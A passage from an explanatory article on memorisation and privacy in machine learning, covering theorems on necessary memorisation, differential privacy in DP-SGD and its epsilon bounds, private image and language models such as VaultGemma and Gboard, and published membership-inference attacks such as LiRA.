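for some constant $c$ that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Since $nd$ is roughly the number of bits in the whole dataset, the model must hold a constant fraction of everything in it. The result covers every training method and every type of model. When there are as many equally common subgroups as records, about 37% of the records are single examples, and for large datasets the proof requires the model to hold up to about 72% of the bits in them. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure is close to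 100%.

They prove the stronger version for a second task, which imitates text prediction. Each subgroup has a hidden string of bits, each training record is a noisy copy of the first part of that string, and the model has to predict the next bit. Because a test can stop at any point in the string, and a single noisy copy doesn't show which bits are wrong, the learner has to keep nearly all of the record, including the errors.

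The memorisation is necessary only because data are scarce. A learner given the population distribution could write down each subgroup's shared attributes without using any records, and its model could be far smaller.

In the same experiment, Brown and colleagues also attacked ordinary models trained on these artificial data. The attacker could query the model and knew the label of a subgroup with one training record. Starting from a random list of attribute values, the attacker tried both values of each attribute in turn and kept the one that made the model more confident in that label. This attack recovered essentially every bit of the targeted records from a logistic regression and 94% from a small neural network. A similar attack on the neural network, which took a majority vote over many random starting lists, recovered 97.7%.

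This is a much more serious leak than membership inference, because the attacker started without any of the person's attributes. But the attack only works if the model has a separate output for each subgroup, so that a person who was the only example of a subgroup has their own output. A face-recognition model might have such outputs. The pneumonia model has a single output, a probability, which it uses for all patients, so an attacker has no output to maximise for a particular patient.

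In one training run, the attacker could recover almost 90% of the bits in these records while the neural network still misclassified nearly every new member of the same subgroups. So a model can memorise a person's details before they improve its accuracy, and poor accuracy on a rare subgroup does not show that its members' data is safe.

### How more examples reduce the burden

The theorem of Brown and colleagues relies on subgroups with only one example. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied subgroups with more examples in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In their basic problem, the learner gets $n$ examples from one cluster of similar people and has to distinguish new members of that cluster from the general population. They measure excess memorisation, the number of bits the model holds about the examples beyond what it holds about the cluster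 as a whole.

Suppose each person has 10,000 yes-or-no attributes, and each member of the cluster matches a typical profile on any given attribute with a probability of 60%. Two members then agree on about 5,200 attributes, compared with 5,000 for two strangers, give or take 50. One example is enough to recognise new members with an error rate of about 2%. To see how much a model must memorise to keep its error to 10%, the argument goes as follows:

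1. To recognise new members this well, the model must contain at least 2.5 bits of information about a random new member.
2. The learner has never seen that person. Anything the model contains about her must come through the training example, and processing data can't create new information.
3. The example is only weakly related to her. They agree on 52% of attributes, which is a correlation of 0.04. A theorem called a strong data processing inequality says that at most a fraction $0.04^2 = 0.0016$ of the information the model holds about the example can also be information about her. The model must therefore hold at least $2.5/0.0016$, or nearly 1,600 bits, about the example.
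4. Some of those bits describe the cluster's typical profile. The correlation between the example and the profile is 0.2, so by the same theorem this is at most $0.2^2$, or 4%, of them. That leaves about 1,500 bits of excess memorisation.

The same reasoning applies when there are more examples, but the link in step 3 gets stronger. An average of several members is closer to the profile than any one of them, because their individual quirks partly cancel. For measurements that follow a normal distribution, Feldman and colleagues prove that the excess memorisation must be at least on the order of

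$$d/n.$$

With ten examples and the same correlations, the bound is about 150 bits for all ten people, so the average per person falls from about 1,500 bits to 15. A simple method comes close to this bound by averaging the examples and keeping only about $d/n$ of the attributes.

With yes-or-no attributes, the need for memorisation falls at about the same rate until there are around $\sqrt{d}$ examples, and it nearly disappears once there are somewhat more than $\sqrt{d} \log d$. A majority vote on each attribute then recovers the whole profile, and the model can store only the profile.

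For the task of Brown and colleagues, the burden falls much faster, at the rate

$$d/2^{2n}.$$

Each extra example divides it by four, so going from one example to five divides it by 256. This happens because members of a subgroup always agree on the shared attributes, while five people agree on a random attribute only one time in 16, so the learner can quickly discard most of the irrelevant attributes. Neither rate includes constants or logarithmic factors.

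A dataset with slightly more records may still require a lot of memorisation. With 1,000 equally common subgroups and 6,900 records, only about seven subgroups would have a single example, so the argument of Brown and colleagues would give only a very small lower bound on memorisation. But at the $d/n$ rate, a model must still memorise about $d/7$ bits for a subgroup with seven examples. Over all the subgroups, this comes to about 2% of the bits in the dataset, ignoring constants.

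### How much of this applies to real models

All these theorems describe artificial populations. Brown and colleagues assume that the subgroups are independent, which they call a significant simplification for images or language, but they expect weaker versions of their results to hold without this assumption. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) finds it unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets.

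Real patients also resemble one another in ways that a doctor could describe in advance, so a hospital usually knows more at the outset than the learners in these theorems do. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) cites another recent result as a reason not to interpret the necessity of memorisation too broadly.

The sizes of real models are further evidence that the strongest result doesn't apply to them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can hold less than 0.5% of its training data, yet people find it useful. Either the constant in the theorem is tiny for natural text, or the model is far from the best possible with the same data.

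The theorems also measure only how much information a model holds, and Brown and colleagues point out that an efficient attacker may not be able to recover it. Their own attack succeeded on a task designed to require memorisation. But anyone with the patient's X-ray can exploit label memorisation with one query. The evidence for label memorisation is also better, because Feldman and Zhang measured it in ordinary image classifiers.

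A hospital can reduce the need for memorisation by collecting more data. With 100,000 patients in the invented example, each rare subgroup would appear about ten times, and probably none would appear just once. The data would still contain about 10,000 one-off cases, but the hospital could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy. Collecting more data helps less under a Zipf distribution, because a larger dataset can bring in new subgroups that appear only once.

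The hospital could also accept lower accuracy. All the results concern learners that come close to the best possible accuracy, and a model can be useful without that. In the example, ignoring every case that is the only one of its kind lowers accuracy by 1.84 points. The hospital could also have the model refer unusual cases to a specialist instead of guessing. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine what they memorise from rare examples to handle new combinations, in which case ignoring those examples would reduce accuracy by more than Feldman's formula implies.

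So line 3 of the argument holds in a limited form. If the data have a long tail and the hospital wants nearly the best possible accuracy, its model must memorise some patients' labels. It doesn't follow that every useful model must do so, or that an outsider could recover most of the records.

### Who bears the cost

The 1.84 points look small because they are an average over everyone. In the example, patients with common conditions lose nothing when the model ignores single examples, while patients in the rare subgroups lose 18.4 points. Differential privacy would have a similar effect. Che and colleagues show that with $\delta = 0$ it limits counterfactual memorisation to

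$$\tanh(\varepsilon/2),$$

which is about 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Fitting a single example in the hospital's data requires a value of 0.5, so the rare subgroups would lose most of the benefit.

Feldman calculates how limiting label memorisation can affect two groups in the same dataset. Each group has 5,000 subgroups with Zipf frequencies, but one group supplies 50,000 records and the other 10,000. Limiting label memorisation to 0.5 raises the error rate by 1.5 points in the larger group and 3.5 points in the smaller one. Even without this limit, the best method would get 11.3% of the smaller group's cases wrong, compared with 1.8% of the larger group's. The limit also affects a more varied group more. If both groups supply 50,000 records but one has 25,000 subgroups instead of 5,000, its error rate rises by 3.1 points and the other's by 1.5.

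*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different theoretical model, in which a network can recognise atypical images only by memorising their particular noise patterns. Feldman and Zhang expect that shrinking a model or shortening its training will also hurt under-represented groups, because both are likely to limit memorisation.

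Without such limits, the same people lose privacy. Brown and colleagues note that the records a successful learner must memorise in their tasks are unique examples from small subgroups, which are the most likely to be sensitive. In return, patients in the rare subgroups get a model that is more accurate for people like them. The one-off patients lose as much privacy, but no future patient benefits.

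Feldman suggests that a developer could balance the losses in accuracy by giving different groups different privacy parameters, if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk. This would weaken protection for the people who are already easiest to single out. Collecting more records from small groups is better where possible, since it improves the model's accuracy for them and reduces how much it has to memorise about each person. But for the rarest diseases, a hospital may have no more patients to recruit.

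## Training with a privacy guarantee

For membership inference and reconstruction, one useful model with a strong differential privacy guarantee would refute line 3 of the argument, because the guarantee limits every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Such models exist, but many of the most accurate models trained with differential privacy have weak guarantees or owe part of their accuracy to data that the guarantee doesn't cover.

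### Private gradient descent

In each step of ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for every record in a batch, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A patient whose diagnosis the model gets badly wrong can have a very long gradient and pull the parameters a long way. The standard private method, DP-SGD, limits each patient's pull and hides it in noise. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe the steps:

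1. Choose a random batch by including each record with probability $q$.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. Add up the gradients, then add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the total.
4. Update the parameters using the noisy total, and start again with a new batch.

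Suppose the model has two parameters, and let $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$. One patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the software shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Leaving this patient out would change each entry of the total by less than 1, while the noise typically changes it by about 2.

Each step still reveals a little about the patients in the batch, so the hospital has to add up the privacy losses. After $T$ steps, ignoring constant factors, the total is roughly

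$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{q\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}.$$

The loss is proportional to $q$ because a patient who isn't in the batch can't affect that step. It grows with the square root of $T$ because each step adds fresh noise. In practice, programs called privacy accountants compute tighter figures.

This calculation assumes that the attacker sees the noisy total from every step, so an attacker who has only the finished model may learn less than $\varepsilon$ allows. Nothing anyone later computes from the model can weaken the guarantee. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) calls this property post-processing.

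### What ε allows an attacker to infer

With $\delta = 0$, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a given patient was in the training data by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore become at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

certain. Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, use the equivalent limit on the attacker's advantage, $(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$.

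An attacker may care more about finding a few members reliably than about average success. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, explains that differential privacy also limits the trade-off between the two kinds of error in a membership test. If the test wrongly flags a share $f$ of outsiders, the share of members it finds is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta.$$

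These limits cover the worst method that satisfies the definition. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD usually gives an attacker less than they allow. If every batch contains all the records, the analysis by Hayes and colleagues reduces the attacker's problem to telling apart two Gaussian distributions with the same spread. The table gives both limits, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ for the Gaussian noise.

| ε | Certainty from even odds, worst method | Certainty, normal noise | Members found with 0.1% false alarms, worst method | Members found, normal noise |
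|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 99.97% | 7.7% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker learns very little under either calculation. At $\varepsilon = 8$, a common setting in research on private training, the definition alone guarantees almost no protection. But with the normal noise, the attacker can find at most about one member in thirteen, though that is 77 times as many as guessing would find.

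Starting odds also matter. If the attacker initially gives Mr X a 1% chance of being in the data, a worst-case method can raise this to at most 6.9% at $\varepsilon = 2$ and 96.8% at $\varepsilon = 8$.

### Limits on reconstruction

Recovering a record usually takes more information than detecting one, so a guarantee too weak to hide membership may still prevent reconstruction. Guo and colleagues give the example of a secret number between 0 and 100, such as an age. If the attacker's estimates are right on average whatever the true age is, their average squared error must be at least

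$$\frac{100^2}{4(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 2$, the typical error is about 20 years. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit falls to 11 months.

The formula holds only for estimates that are right on average, which matters because a biased guess can be more accurate. If people's ages are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an attacker who always answers 50 is typically wrong by 29 years without looking at the model. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula's limit is 38 years, so the attacker would do better to ignore the model and answer 50. The full theorem also covers biased estimates, but its limit then depends on how they are biased.

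Hayes and colleagues bound the chance of an exact reconstruction. If an attacker could guess the secret with probability $\kappa$ before seeing the model, then with $\delta = 0$ the chance afterwards is at most

$$\kappa e^{\varepsilon}.$$

One suggested example is a photo of a car whose number plate has four unknown digits. There are 10,000 possibilities, so at $\varepsilon = 2$ the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most about 0.07%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit rises to about 30%. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) finds essentially the same factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for attacks on many people at once. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) derives a single bound for all three risks in its title.

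Experiments suggest that whole images are fairly safe from reconstruction even at high $\varepsilon$. Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker every other training record and the noisy gradients from every step. Without a list of candidate images, the attack began to recover MNIST digits only when $\varepsilon$ was between 100 and 1,000, and CIFAR-10 photos only when it was between 1,000 and 10,000. Balle and colleagues also show that very weak guarantees are enough to protect against an attacker who knows little about the target.

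An attacker who has a short list of candidates does much better. In another MNIST experiment, the attacker knew that the missing image was one of ten, so a random guess would be right 10% of the time. The attack's success also depended on batch size, so two models with the same $\varepsilon$ can carry quite different risks. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each batch contained 1% of the data, and 32% when each batch contained 99%. The theoretical limits were about 20% and 35%.

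The protection is weakest when the secret is a single bit, as in the reconstruction theorems. Suppose every patient reports their bit truthfully with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$ and lies otherwise. This satisfies differential privacy, but *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026) points out that at $\varepsilon \approx 2.2$ about 90% of the reported bits are true. An outsider who believes the reports has reconstructed the database by the 90% standard. So differential privacy rules out the severe privacy loss described by the fundamental law only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

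### How accurate private image classifiers are

On easy tasks, strong privacy now reduces accuracy very little. Guo and colleagues cite a 2020 evaluation in which practically every private method needed $\varepsilon$ of at least 2 for reasonable accuracy on MNIST. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ closely matches that of the same model trained without privacy.

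Losses are much larger on harder tasks, unless the developer starts from a model already trained on other images. The CIFAR-10 results in the table are from Hayes and colleagues, who privately trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. The ImageNet result without extra data is from Cyffers, and the one with extra data is from *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022).

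| Task | Extra images, not protected | ε | Private accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 1 | 61.9% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 10 | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet | none | 8 | 39.2% | about 90% |
| ImageNet | a very large collection | 0.5 | 83.8% | about 90% |

The 90% figure is for the best ordinary ImageNet classifiers of any design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. But Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, is right that meaningful privacy can lower accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and the first row shows a loss of 32 points.

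None of these datasets resembles a hospital's. Mokhtari and colleagues argue that methods that work on everyday photos may not work on medical images, partly because public collections contain few similar pictures. They recommend testing private training on chest X-rays and retinal scans, with $\varepsilon$ fixed at 1, 3, 5 and 8 so that researchers can compare results. They also want to see how accurate public models are without any training on the private images. Such a model has $\varepsilon = 0$ with respect to the hospital's patients, and if it is more accurate than the privately trained model, the hospital has no reason to use its patients' data.

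### Private language models

Developers often adapt a general language model to sensitive data by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has fine-tuned models of several billion parameters with a privacy guarantee.

With little training data, a privacy guarantee can make a model much less accurate. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, fine-tuned two models on 5,000 invented medical records plus 100 special records, some repeated up to 64 times. Each special record contained a made-up drug name, so a model could assign that name a high probability only by memorising it. DP-SGD at $\varepsilon = 8$ greatly reduced this memorisation compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but made the models substantially worse at predicting new records. Having another language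 model rewrite the records and replace rare details gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy. However, rewriting provides no privacy guarantee, so a stronger attack might reveal memorisation that these tests missed.

The best counterexample to line 3 is probably the English model that Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained to correct and predict words in Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* reports a test comparing it with the model already in use, which also had a privacy guarantee, with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed equally fast and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often with both models, although the new model used only a third of the privacy budget.

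Daly and colleagues also give that budget on another scale, zCDP, where it is 0.215 for the new model and 0.641 for the old one. By a standard conversion with $\delta = 10^{-8}$, these correspond to $\varepsilon$ of about 4.2 and 7.5. Because the method adds normally distributed noise, an attacker who starts with even odds about whether a device took part could become at most 63% certain with the new model, compared with 71% with the old one. The guarantee covers everything a device contributed. The test doesn't show how well a keyboard model trained without privacy protection would perform, but this one is clearly useful, and nobody can reliably tell from it whose device took part.

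Larger language models are a less convincing counterexample. Google trained VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, from scratch with $\varepsilon \le 2$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It was the largest open model of its kind when the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) came out, and Google does not appear to have released a successor. The report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

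| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In a Google blog post also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say private training is about five years behind ordinary training. VaultGemma's HellaSwag score suggests a somewhat larger gap on that test. But VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and design, which may explain some of its deficit against Gemma 3.

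The privacy results are much better. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier and later Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

Whether VaultGemma refutes line 3 therefore depends on what "useful" means. VaultGemma probably qualifies if a useful model only has to do something of value, but it does not qualify if a useful model has to compete with current ordinary models.

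### Why more data makes privacy cheaper

The limit $C$ on one patient's gradient doesn't depend on the number of patients, so in a larger dataset the same amount of noise can hide each patient's contribution while having less effect on the average.

The accounting formula shows by how much. If a batch contains $B$ of $n$ records, then $q = B/n$. Solving for $\sigma$ and dividing the noise by the batch size gives the noise in each entry of the average gradient:

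$$\frac{\sigma C}{B} \approx \frac{C\sqrt{T \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}.$$

The batch size cancels, and doubling the number of records halves the noise. With $d$ parameters, the norm of the noise vector is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the noise in a single parameter. This gives the same $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$ that privacy adds to the excess risk in the hardest convex problems.

The table shows the length of the noise for 1,000 steps at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-8}$, ignoring constant factors. After clipping, the average gradient can't be longer than $C$.

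| Parameters | Records | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10,000 | 0.06 $C$ |
| 1.5 million | 10,000 | 17 $C$ |
| 1.5 million | 10 million | 0.017 $C$ |

A hospital with 10,000 patients could easily fit a private logistic regression. If it trained the pneumonia network from scratch, the noise vector in each step would be at least 17 times as long as the signal. Noise from different steps partly cancels, but the hospital would still do better to find more patients, use a smaller model, or start from a public one.

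The formula works only if the batches are large enough. With small batches, $\sigma$ falls below about 1 and the privacy loss rises much faster, so large datasets also require a lot of computing. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* by training language models of up to 778 million parameters with 18 noise levels. With a small computing budget, extra data helped little. With data from 100 million people at $\varepsilon = 1$, extra computing stopped helping once the model had about 114 million parameters.

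By one estimate, the best private model for a given computing budget is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Training a billion-parameter model well at an $\varepsilon$ of about 10 might require data from a billion people. A company like Google may be able to get data from that many people, but no hospital has that many patients.

The amount of noise required also depends on how a developer uses the data. Each round of Gboard training used 6,500 devices. Under Google's older system, the same device could take part in up to eight of 5,000 rounds, because the system had to use whichever devices were available. The new system first collected data from 11.8 million devices, then spread the devices evenly over the rounds, so none took part more than three times. For the same privacy budget, this cut the required noise multiplier $\sigma$ from 9.54 to 5.16.

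### Rules that nobody can learn privately

For some families of yes-or-no rules, no amount of data is enough to learn with a privacy guarantee. The test for this uses a guessing game. An opponent names a case, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent announces the correct one. The opponent may choose the labels during the game, as long as some rule in the family fits all of them. The family's Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force.

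In the blood-marker example, with 1,023 possible readings, there are 1,024 ways to place the cut-off. In each round, the opponent names the middle remaining reading and contradicts the learner's guess, which halves the number of possible cut-offs. This can happen ten times, so the Littlestone dimension is 10. If the readings can be any real number, the opponent can keep doing this forever, so the dimension is infinite.

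A family of rules has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long chains of threshold functions, which are rules that apply a cut-off. A chain of length $k$ has $k$ cases in a fixed order and $k$ rules. The first rule labels every case positive, the second labels all but the first case positive, and so on, until the last rule labels only the last case positive. Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran proved in 2019 that differentially private methods can't learn families with infinite Littlestone dimension. Bun, Livni and Moran proved in 2020 that private methods can learn all the others.

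This result matters less in practice than it seems to, because a hospital can round its readings and computers store numbers with limited precision anyway. The number of records a private learner needs to find a cut-off grows roughly with the number of times one must take a logarithm to get from the number of possible readings down to 1 or less. In base 2, that is 4 times for 1,023 readings and only 5 for the $2^{64}$ values that fit in 64 bits. Private learning of exact cut-offs is therefore impossible, but privacy requires only a modest number of extra records for rounded ones. For models with many parameters, the added error of $\sqrt{d}/(\varepsilon n)$ is usually the more serious problem.

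### Whose data the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers one record, but a person may have several. CheXpert, the chest X-ray collection that Mokhtari and colleagues recommend, has 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 each. If a hospital trains with $\varepsilon = 2$ per image, a patient with four images has a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 8$. The hospital can avoid this by treating all of a patient's images as one record and clipping their combined gradient, but this usually requires more noise.

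VaultGemma's guarantee has the same gap. Documents could appear up to seven times in its training data, and the guarantee treats each copy separately. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in a single sequence, the model will answer almost as if it had never trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain the fact, the model may be able to provide it. They consider per-user protection better when the developer knows which data belong to which user.

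Nobody knows this for web text. Desfontaines calls person-level protection fundamentally impossible there but often feasible for fine-tuning data. Even a list of authors would not be enough, because people write about each other. If Mary's sister and three friends all mention her illness in messages, removing Mary's own messages leaves the information in the data.

DP-SGD may protect repeated records in practice even when its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, it still prevented memorisation of drug names that appeared in 64 copies of a record. The simple rule for groups gives $\varepsilon = 512$ for all the copies together, which is too large to guarantee meaningful protection. But the tests measured only the probability the model assigned to each name, and a better attack might have detected more memorisation.

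Pretraining data raises a similar problem because the guarantee doesn't cover it. The best ImageNet result at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ depended on pretraining with other images. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning doesn't erase personal information a model has already memorised from public text, so calling the result "private" can mislead people. Cyffers adds that the public and private datasets in such experiments often overlap. If a private photo is also in the public dataset, the stated $\varepsilon$ doesn't describe that photo's real exposure.

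This weakens many of the most impressive results as evidence against line 3. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model with a strong privacy guarantee can say that its own patients are protected, but not that the finished model leaks no one's data.

Critics also object that nobody knows which $\varepsilon$ to choose. Cyffers replies that any careful alternative would face the same difficulty, because it comes from measuring privacy risk at all. The same $\varepsilon$ can mean different things in different settings. If a survey asks people to pick their favourite emoji from a list of 3,790 and protects them by randomly changing some answers, $\varepsilon = 1.1$ makes 99.92% of the reported emojis false. For a yes-or-no question, the same $\varepsilon$ makes only 25% of the answers false. This variation is a good reason to report the limits on specific attacks alongside $\varepsilon$, but a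 guarantee of 8 is still weaker than a guarantee of 1.

### The law as a budget

Private training is still subject to the fundamental law. The noise added at every step prevents the model from answering too many questions about its training data too precisely, but it also makes the model less accurate. Privacy is then lost gradually rather than in the sudden failure the law describes, as each new accurate answer computed from the records uses up part of a privacy budget.

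Querying a finished model uses no privacy budget, but training another model on the same patients does. Suppose the hospital retrains every month with Gaussian noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, and publishes each version. Adding up the monthly values of $\varepsilon$ gives 12 after a year, while tighter accounting gives about 4. If a patient's record is in every version, an attacker who starts with even odds could become at most 55% certain after the first release, 68% after a year and 93% after ten years. To keep the limit at 55% for ten years, the hospital would need about 11 times as much noise in every version. Withdrawing the old models wouldn't restore the budget, because outsiders may have kept copies.

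## What attacks recover from trained models

Most models have no privacy guarantee, so people attack them to find out what they reveal. Most of these attacks attempt either membership inference or extraction, and a model can be vulnerable to one but not the other.

### From shadow models to the likelihood-ratio test

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked models built by commercial services from Google and Amazon. Customers of these services uploaded a dataset and got back a model they could query but not inspect. The attackers trained "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. Since they knew which records had gone into each shadow model, they could train another program to infer from a model's predictions whether a record was in its training data. They then used this program on the target.

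Each target model was trained on 10,000 purchase records to classify shoppers. The attack's median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. It was over 70% against models trained on Texas hospital discharge records.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues introduced a stronger attack called LiRA, for likelihood-ratio attack, which allows for the fact that some records are easier to predict than others. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, explain how it works. To find out whether Mr X's X-ray was in the training data, the attacker trains many reference models, half of them with his X-ray and half without. Each one gives some probability $p$ to his true diagnosis, which the attacker converts to

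$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

because the converted values roughly follow a normal distribution. This produces two bell curves, one for models trained with the X-ray and one for models trained without it. The attacker then compares the height of the two curves at the real model's value.

Suppose the reference models trained with his X-ray typically give 99%, which converts to 4.6, and the others typically give 95%, which converts to 2.9. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.5, a 99% prediction from the real model is about 230 times as likely if his X-ray was in the data as if it wasn't. For an easy X-ray that every model gets right with 99% confidence, the same prediction would be no evidence that it was in the data.

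### Why false alarms matter so much

Most people an attacker might ask about were never in the training data. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates who were, $t$ the share of those members that the attack finds, and $f$ the share of outsiders it wrongly flags. The share of flagged people who really are members is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 patients live in a city of a million people, so $\pi$ is 1%. An attack that finds 10% of the patients and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 1,000 correct flags and 9,900 false ones, so 9% of its flags are right. If it wrongly flags 0.001% of everyone else instead, it produces about 10 false flags, and 99% of its flags are right. For this reason, researchers now usually fix the false-alarm rate at 0.1% or less and report how many members the attack finds.

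Average measures can rank attacks in the wrong order. A common one, the AUC, is the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random outsider. In one of Jebreel and Sánchez's tests on CIFAR-10 photos, a crude attack that applied a single cut-off to every photo had an AUC of 60%, while a low-compute version of LiRA had 56%. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the crude attack found 0.1% of the members, no better than guessing, while the low-compute LiRA found 3.3%.

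### LiRA against well-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier tests overstated LiRA's strength, partly because the target models were overconfident about their training data. They repeated the tests with 256 reference models and three kinds of training. The first followed the original LiRA experiments, the second added stronger measures against overfitting, and the third also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives results for the full version of LiRA at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

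| Data and training | Accuracy on new cases | Loss on new cases ÷ loss on training cases | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |
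| Traffic signs, original | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| Purchases, original | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| Purchases, less overfitting | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% |

The original CIFAR-10 models were only about six percentage points more accurate on training photos than on new ones, but their loss was 71 times higher on the new ones. Accuracy counts only mistakes, while loss also depends on the model's confidence, which LiRA exploits. So a hospital that checks only the accuracy gap could miss most of the risk.

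For all three image collections, the most accurate model was also the hardest to attack. This is evidence against the idea that a model has to leak more about its training records to become more useful. However, much of the pretrained models' accuracy came from ImageNet, and the tests did not measure what those models revealed about ImageNet's photos.

An attacker also has to choose a cut-off without knowing who was in the training data. Earlier tests set it using the target model's scores on known members and outsiders, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez set it using the reference models instead, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. For the CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, the actual rate averaged 0.033%. On average, 91% of the photos flagged were members when 10% of the candidates were, and 67% when only 1% were. For the pretrained models, the average was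 71% even when 10% of the candidates were members. Retraining with different random choices also changed which photos the attack flagged, though the ranking of photos by vulnerability was more stable.

A person flagged by an attack that is right 67% of the time can still plausibly deny being in the dataset. But the flag raises an outsider's estimate that they are in it from 1% to 67%, which could matter a great deal if the dataset is a list of cancer patients. Jebreel and Sánchez themselves say that moderate precision doesn't remove the risk. The small number of people flagged limits the damage more than the moderate precision does. Even with the favourable cut-off, the attack found only about 0.25% of the members at this setting.

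### Membership in language models

LiRA takes too much computation to use on the largest language models, because the attacker would have to train many copies of the model. Researchers mostly tried attacks that need less computation, and these often did little better than guessing. Some researchers reported much better results, but they had compared training text with text written after the model's cut-off date, so their attacks could succeed by detecting which text was newer.

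In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the attacks were weak or the models were safe. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 reference models for each attack. When each model was trained with a single pass over the amount of text usually recommended for its size, LiRA beat guessing, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. For the largest model, the AUC was 0.553.

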